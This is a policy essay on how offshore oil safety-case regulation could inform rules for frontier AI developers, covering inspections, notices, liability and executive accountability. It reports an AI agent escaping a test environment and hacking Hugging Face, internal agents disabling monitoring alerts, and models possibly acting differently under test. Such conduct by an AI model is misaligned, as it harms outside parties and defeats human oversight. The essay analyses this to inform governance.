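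But Claude Opus 4 had been on sale since May, so the pilot resembles the safety cases that operators wrote in the early 1990s for platforms that were already producing oil. A company that finds a serious weakness at that stage has to consider withdrawing a product that earns it money, which gives it a strong incentive to judge the risk acceptable. METR's review helps with this problem, but METR could not require a withdrawal.

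### The Hugging Face attack

The most serious public test of a developer's safety promises so far involved a model that had not been released. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents, a model able to act on its own, had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI doesn't dispute any of this and has called the attack a "warning shot".

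Whether OpenAI broke the law remains in dispute. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, then served a subpoena, and sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company.

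California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta's office also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by claiming that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant supervision while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The office says the attack lasted more than two days, involved hundreds of agents, and was one of at least 80 cyber incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested these allegations.

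OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It says it has published a technical report and a separate independent one, told the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards, and is cooperating with the Attorney General. In its complaint, the state disputes that OpenAI is cooperating and accuses it of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

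If the allegations are true, the written assurance was better than the practice, which is a familiar failure. The allegations also suggest that a transparency report wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the models were still experimental. An inspector who tested the isolation of OpenAI's research systems might have found the weakness, though a regulator's staff would have needed considerable skill to find an unknown software flaw.

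The reported legal grounds are public nuisance and unfair competition, which are much older and broader than SB 53. They also let the state seek more than a civil penalty, the only remedy SB 53 provides. Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

SB 53 might also be hard to apply. Developers have to report only four kinds of incident, some of which the legislature narrowed to cases that cause actual harm. Three require death, injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent could therefore attack another company without its developer having to report it, if nobody was hurt and the agent didn't deceive its developer in this way. Offshore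 operators, by contrast, have to report even gas leaks that never ignite.

### A dispute over what a framework meant

One earlier allegation did concern SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its *Preparedness Framework* required. OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that this classification required safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, and said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

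This accusation came from a campaign group and doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, but the ambiguity makes SB 53 harder to enforce. HSE found in 2007 that many operators' performance standards were too general to measure equipment against. A developer that writes its own rules can make the same mistake or choose loose wording deliberately, and a court would then have to decide what the company had promised. If a regulator had needed to accept the framework, it could have asked for clearer wording before the release.

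### Who is answerable inside a developer

Bonta's suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group but apparently none of their directors. He would have found little in the AI statutes to help him choose one. New York's three contacts answer the state's questions but don't become liable for the answers. Under the European code, companies are expected to assign responsibility for serious risks, including at board level, but the code sets no personal penalty.

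California's SB 53 makes it harder for directors to say they didn't know about serious risks. A large developer must let employees who handle those risks raise concerns anonymously, and must share their reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report that accuses a director of wrongdoing isn't shared with that director. The board of an oil company that never looks at its audits doesn't get regular warnings like these. But SB 53 doesn't require directors to act on the reports, so the reports would mostly help someone suing them under another law.

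The complaint could come from a shareholder. Many large AI developers are Delaware companies, so the ruling described earlier covers their executives as well as their directors. But shareholders have little reason to complain about a risk that has so far been profitable.

Anthropic is an example of how unusual the control of an AI developer can be. Public shareholders get almost no control under its October 2026 filing to sell shares, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects most of the board. A single share, held through a company owned by the seven founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

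Investors can't replace the board. This could make it easier for directors to put safety ahead of profit, but it also prevents investors who become worried about safety from replacing them. The trustees can choose different directors, but they depend on the company and its critics to tell them when they should. The filing identifies who holds power but, unlike a bank's statement of responsibilities, doesn't make any of those people legally responsible for a particular safeguard. If Anthropic broke its safety framework, the state laws would penalise the company but not its trustees, founders or directors.

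## What should safety case rules for AI developers take from this record?

No AI law yet requires a regulator to accept a safety case before a developer uses or releases a model, but researchers have been discussing the idea since 2024. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed two uses for safety cases. Within a company, one team would write the case, another would review it, and senior managers would use it to decide whether to train or release a model. A government could use the same document to judge whether the developer had done enough to control its risks.

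Buhl and colleagues' reasons resemble Coglianese and Lazer's case for planning rules. They argue that AI changes too fast for officials to write good fixed rules, that developers know far more than officials do, and that only a handful of rich companies would have to comply. But they concede there is little evidence that safety cases work in any industry, and they advise decision-makers not to rely on AI safety cases until the methods are more robust.

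Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have adopted the safety case document but left out most of the process behind it. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and update it until the system is retired. Much of the AI work instead takes a finished model and argues that it is safe because tests found nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because they passed test flights. For an AI model, those decisions include which material about weapons to leave out of the training data.

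This criticism is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who also recommend starting the safety case during development and updating it after release. It fits Anthropic's pilot report better, since that came out five months after Claude Opus 4 went on sale. But Feakins and colleagues only outline a lifelong safety case and give no evidence that one would make models safer. British oil companies had to maintain their safety cases for the life of each platform, and many still let their equipment decay.

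Other researchers doubt that safety cases would help at all. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that writing one would encourage people to argue that a model is safe when they should be collecting evidence. Leveson's objection about confirmation bias is the same. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, and that Greenblatt's complaint applies to "paper safety", meaning documents that rubber-stamp a decision. But the Nimrod case shows that engineers can fall far short of writing a proper safety case. Haddon-Cave proposed calling the document a "risk case" instead, but according to Feakins and colleagues the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea.

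Greenblatt also expects developers to keep building dangerous models even if they can't write a convincing case for them. If he is right, voluntary safety cases will change few decisions. The offshore record supports him, since HSE got its early improvements from operators that needed its acceptance. That is a reason to give an outside body the final decision, though this is also the hardest provision to get through a legislature.

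### What the case would have to show

An oil company can estimate how often a valve fails from decades of records, but AI developers have no agreed tests for many of the hazards they worry about. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to argue that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That argument stops being true as models improve, and the developer must then argue that its safeguards would contain the model or that the model reliably won't misuse its abilities. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues found no well-established way to support either argument.

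Their illustrative safety case treats a model as unacceptable if it has a 1 in 10 million or greater chance each year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Developers could not confirm by observation that a model is below this limit. If such events occurred at random, they would need about 30 million years without one (−ln(0.05) ÷ 10⁻⁷) to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk was below the limit. They would have to rely on indirect evidence, as oil companies do, but with much poorer data.

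Tests can also miss behaviour that is rare but frequent enough to matter. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. A tester who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If customers run a million tasks a day, it will happen about 100 times daily.

Legislators also have to choose how safe is safe enough. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July 2026 bill, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is much weaker than ALARP. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and an expected $5 billion of catastrophic harm, and a $10 million safeguard would halve the harm. The model would pass the bill's test without the safeguard, but ALARP would require the developer to add it because it prevents harm worth 250 times its cost. If lawmakers copy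 only one part of the offshore regime, the ALARP standard may be more useful than the requirement to write a safety case.

### Checking the system itself

The best-supported lesson from the offshore record is that inspectors should look at the equipment. At Goliat, site visits revealed far more breaches than documents and interviews did, and at Mongstad, an audit of the management system missed the rusted pipes. These are only a few cases, but British inspectors have also found gaps between documents and practice for two decades.

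For an AI developer, the system includes the company's own testing and monitoring as well as the model. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have government staff examine both. They could find from testing the model that it has passed a danger threshold and the developer has done nothing about it, or from examining the company that it never ran the tests it promised. Senate negotiators have discussed similar powers for the commerce secretary, who could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

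In some ways an AI inspector would have an easier job than an offshore one. A regulator can take an exact copy of a model and rerun the developer's tests on it as often as it likes, which nobody can do with an oil platform.

A clean result from a direct check would be weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than it is offshore, because Buhl and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model might change its behaviour to pass a test. Direct checks are still worth copying, because an inspector who relied on the developer's logs might be reading an incomplete record, even if everyone at the company was honest. The Associated Press reports that California's complaint against OpenAI cites an October 2026 report in which the company said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

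### When a fault comes back

The Norwegian regulator found deficiencies in Goliat's control of ignition sources four years in a row before it let the platform start production. A fixed scale of responses, with a heavier sanction for each repeat, would have given Eni reason to expect something worse than another finding. The evidence for such a scale is moderate at best. Stopping production at Goliat got results within about two months, and studies of ordinary workplaces suggest that penalties help. But none of that research compared a fixed scale with letting inspectors choose the response.

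Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for federal law, would increase penalties for repeated violations and for developers with higher worldwide revenue. It also suggests that an agency could bar a developer from releasing further models until it had corrected its violations. Such a ban, like an offshore shutdown, would cost more when the business it halts earns more.

Daily fines are a milder option. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In the earlier example, delaying a release for a week to finish safety tests cost a large developer $20 million. A week of fines for one violation would come to at most $7 million, so the developer would still save money by skipping the tests. The maximum for three violations would be $21 million, enough to make the delay worthwhile if the developer were certain to be caught.

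Repeat breaches are harder to identify in AI. A rusty pipe remains the same pipe until someone replaces it, but a developer can withdraw a faulty model and describe the next model's fault as new. The scale would have to track repeated failures of a safeguard, such as the isolation of test environments, across a developer's models. Fixed escalation would also give developers more reason to fight the first finding in court, and inspectors might hesitate to record a breach that would automatically halt a company's releases.

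### A 21-day notice and a 12-day release cycle

HSE's *Notices* says a British improvement notice can't take effect until at least 21 days after the inspector issues it. The company can appeal during that time, and an appeal suspends the notice until the tribunal decides.

Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, or one every 12 days on average. That day, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, described Google's releases as still accelerating. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports a slower earlier pace for Google's cheaper "Flash" models. The table shows how many models a developer would release at each pace before a notice fell due.

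| Time allowed by the notice | At four models in 49 days | At four models in 106 days |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days, the legal minimum | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Six months, slightly less than Shell had to correct Penguins | 15 | 7 |

An improvement notice should require changes to the developer's process, because a notice that required changes to one model could easily be out of date before its deadline. If a developer had skipped its tests for hacking ability, for example, the notice would require it to run them before every release from then on. This fits British law, in which an improvement notice is addressed to whoever broke a legal duty and can require them to fix the cause. Successive models may also share training methods and safeguards, so a fault in the process can affect all of them.

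Some decisions about individual models still need separate review. The FRONTIER Act distinguishes a "material modification" of a developer's safety framework from a "substantial modification" of a model. Substantial modifications include adding a significant new feature or releasing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A regulator could issue process notices for faults in the framework and require an updated safety case for each substantial modification.

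Twenty-one days is too long if a model is already dangerous. HSE can issue an immediate prohibition notice when an activity risks serious personal injury, even if the company hasn't broken any law. An AI regulator would need a similar power in at least three situations:

- A model in use, including inside the company, could cause serious harm before an improvement notice took effect.
- A developer is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, which it can't recall once people have copied them.
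- A developer has let the deadline on a process notice pass and is still using the models that the fault affects.

The legal test would also have to cover more than personal injury, since an AI agent can break into another company's computers without injuring anyone.

Several American proposals from 2026 would create emergency powers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the powers in the FRONTIER Act. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* covers another House bill, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) covers a draft that Anthropic shared with members of Congress.

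| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Main limits and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | 45 days provisionally, then 90 days at a time; up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying, and criminal liability if wilful |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | Up to $20 million a day for disobeying |
| ARI's blueprint | Senior officials named in the law | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court for longer |
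| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Only for a near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |

All four powers are meant for catastrophes. An HSE inspector, by contrast, can stop one dangerous job while the rest of the platform keeps working. The FRONTIER Act would provide for daily fines, but officials would still have no quick way to stop a smaller danger, such as one badly isolated experiment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, argues that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events, though this overlooks the fines.

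The power to stop a model must also cover models that the public can't use. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) calls for mandatory vetting of whether models are safe to release to the public. Vetting at release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which involved an unreleased model. ARI avoids this gap by counting internal use as deployment.

The government may stop models even without a clear legal power to do so. ARI says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria, and the Commerce Department has used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models. Under a prohibition notice with written reasons and a right of appeal, the developer would at least know what it had to fix.

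### An executive who signs

The evidence for personal accountability is weaker than the evidence for inspection. The Delaware study depends on a change in one state's law. Tony Gibson's conviction after a death at Ports of Auckland shows that a court can hold the head of a large organisation to account, but it doesn't show that other chief executives changed their behaviour.

The mildest proposals, from ARI and Anthropic, would require each developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework. Anthropic would also require the developer to certify every year that it had complied, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. But the developer, not the officer, would make that certification, so being named might add little to the officer's personal risk.

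An early draft of California's SB 1047 would have required a developer's chief technology officer to sign an annual certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) argues for rules modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law, passed after a series of accounting scandals, that made chief executives certify their companies' accounts. The paper notes that AI companies now report on their own safety evaluations without personal liability for misrepresentation.

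The AI Agent Accountability Act, a Senate bill from October 2026, targets harm instead of false certificates. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking when they knew, or had reason to know, what their agents could do. Senator Chris Murphy, a sponsor, said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly or face prison.

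The words "had reason to know" matter because a certificate limited to what the executive actually knows would reward executives for not asking. But they also make honest mistakes riskier. California took the opposite approach when it narrowed SB 53's ban on false statements to exempt those that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, as the California State Assembly notes. That is fair to executives working with an immature science, but it means prosecutors must prove that a claim was unreasonable when experts don't agree on how to test it.

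A port's chief executive can find out whether crews keep clear of working cranes, but no AI executive can be equally sure that a model is safe. The certificate should therefore cover facts the executive can check, such as whether staff ran every test promised in the framework, whether the monitoring worked, and whether the regulator received the bad results along with the good ones. It would also be easier to prove in court that a statement about any of these facts was false.

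### Staff and access before the duty begins

England made landlords write safety cases while their regulator was still recruiting, and set safety case standards for hospital software without routine outside checks. Both results support setting up a capable regulator before requiring safety cases, although AI developers have far more money and expertise than most landlords or hospitals.

HSE had more than four and a half years between taking over offshore safety and the deadline for having safety cases accepted. The FRONTIER Act would give a new official in the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing private verifiers. Developers' first compliance audits would be due about a year after the bill became law.

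Few outsiders could do this work today. Brundage (2026) writes that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Anthropic accepts that no mature group of independent evaluators exists, but would still require developers to start using at least one evaluator within six months. ARI wants the government to examine every developer itself at first, with private verifiers joining later. Eventually the government would assign one verifier for each type of risk, and the developer would choose another. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. These rules would correct a weakness of offshore verification, where the operator chooses the verifier.

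An industry-funded regulator might be able to pay enough to attract experts. Lawfare reports that Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal supervision. Senator Josh Hawley, Murphy's co-sponsor, rejects letting AI companies write the regulations. HSE's experience suggests separating the question of who funds the regulator from who writes its rules, since oil companies pay for HSE's time but don't set its standards or choose its inspectors.

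Waiting for a fully staffed regulator could be dangerous, because models may improve faster than an agency can hire. Buhl and colleagues suggest an interim stage in which developers submit safety cases but the regulator can't penalise them or restrict their releases. The regulator's staff would learn by reading real cases. This seems sensible if the government has a separate emergency power and the law sets a date for the interim stage to end. Without an end date, the duty could go unenforced for years, as happened with the hospital standards.

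### Publishing what inspectors find

The evidence for publicity is among the strongest for any measure here. The studies of OSHA's press releases and of mining companies' financial reports both had credible comparison groups, though neither measured rare disasters.

The OSHA press releases worked only where unions were strong. AI researchers have another kind of bargaining power because they are hard to replace. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said he resigned partly because people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Reuters reported that alarm about AI grew afterwards. Published inspection findings would give employees something more specific to object to.

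Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that developers have often taken weeks or months to disclose that agents had broken out, and have sometimes done so only after independent researchers found out. In September OpenAI published a new policy that favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain. A regulator that published its own findings wouldn't have to depend on such promises.

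Unlike a report about loose grating on a drilling rig, however, a report on how to bypass an AI model's safeguards might help someone cause harm. The regulator could publish the type and severity of a fault immediately and withhold the technical details until the developer had fixed it. Anthropic would let developers redact sensitive details but have the independent evaluator say publicly whether the redactions were appropriate, which would be a useful addition to the Illinois law.

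### Protecting people outside the company

An offshore platform's crew has a strong reason to report a leak because they may die if it ignites. Hugging Face's staff had no part in OpenAI's tests and could not complain about them beforehand. Inspectors have to do some of the work for people outside a developer that safety representatives do for crews offshore, and the courts have to deal with much of the rest.

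The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has published a model bill for strict liability, under which a developer must pay for harm even if nobody can prove it was careless. The Institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence. This is a good argument for compensation, but strict liability is less convincing as a way to prevent the worst disasters, because no company can pay more than it owns. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point to the same problem in nuclear power. Since 1957, American law has capped nuclear operators' liability for radiation damage, and a severe accident could cost far more than the cap.

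Others want to offer developers legal protection in return for safety work. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill separate from the law Illinois later passed, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect participating developers from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models.

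The offshore record is a reason not to let a published protocol or a certificate protect an AI developer in court. An offshore operator remains responsible for its installation after HSE accepts the safety case. Legal protection would also give developers a reason to look for the least demanding reviewer. ARI and Anthropic both say that compliance shouldn't give a developer immunity.

### The case against importing the regime

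Researchers attributed £1.2–1.4 billion of costs up to 1995 to the British rules, which works out at about £5–6 million for each of the 225 existing installations. A developer that released a model every 12 days would need about 30 safety cases a year if each release required its own. A more practical rule would require one case for a group of similar models, with an update for each substantial modification.

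Compliance costs could also protect the largest companies from competition. Suppose a safety case team costs $20 million a year. A developer that just meets the FRONTIER Act's highest spending threshold, $10 billion over three years, would spend about 0.6% of its development budget on the team. A newcomer with a development budget of $100 million a year would spend 20%. Exempting smaller developers solves this problem but may leave out dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds for computing power and spending, but not lower them. As developers learn to train more capable models with less computing power, the law could cover fewer dangerous models.

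Some people in the industry think holding models back is the wrong approach. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that spreading AI widely would help society adapt, and they compare this with making cars safer through better roads and seat belt laws. Delaying a useful model does delay its benefits, and some weaknesses appear only when many people use it. But wider access wouldn't have protected Hugging Face from an agent that was still in testing.

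False assurance is a more serious objection than cost. If the government accepts a safety case, the public and the developer's own managers may stop worrying about a model that nobody knows how to test properly. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. An AI regulator with few experts could encourage the same habit. The regulator could reduce this danger by publishing the weaknesses in each case it accepted, and by refusing to accept a case when the available tests couldn't support its main claim.

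For well-understood hazards, specific rules may be better than safety cases. A rule that developers must cut test environments off from the internet would be easier to check than a long argument that an agent probably won't escape. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety case arguments into fixed standards, which they consider too rigid. Buhl and colleagues would combine the two, using safety cases for the newest models and turning the best practices into precise rules for later models of similar ability. Britain did something similar offshore when it required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines three years before it made operators write safety cases.
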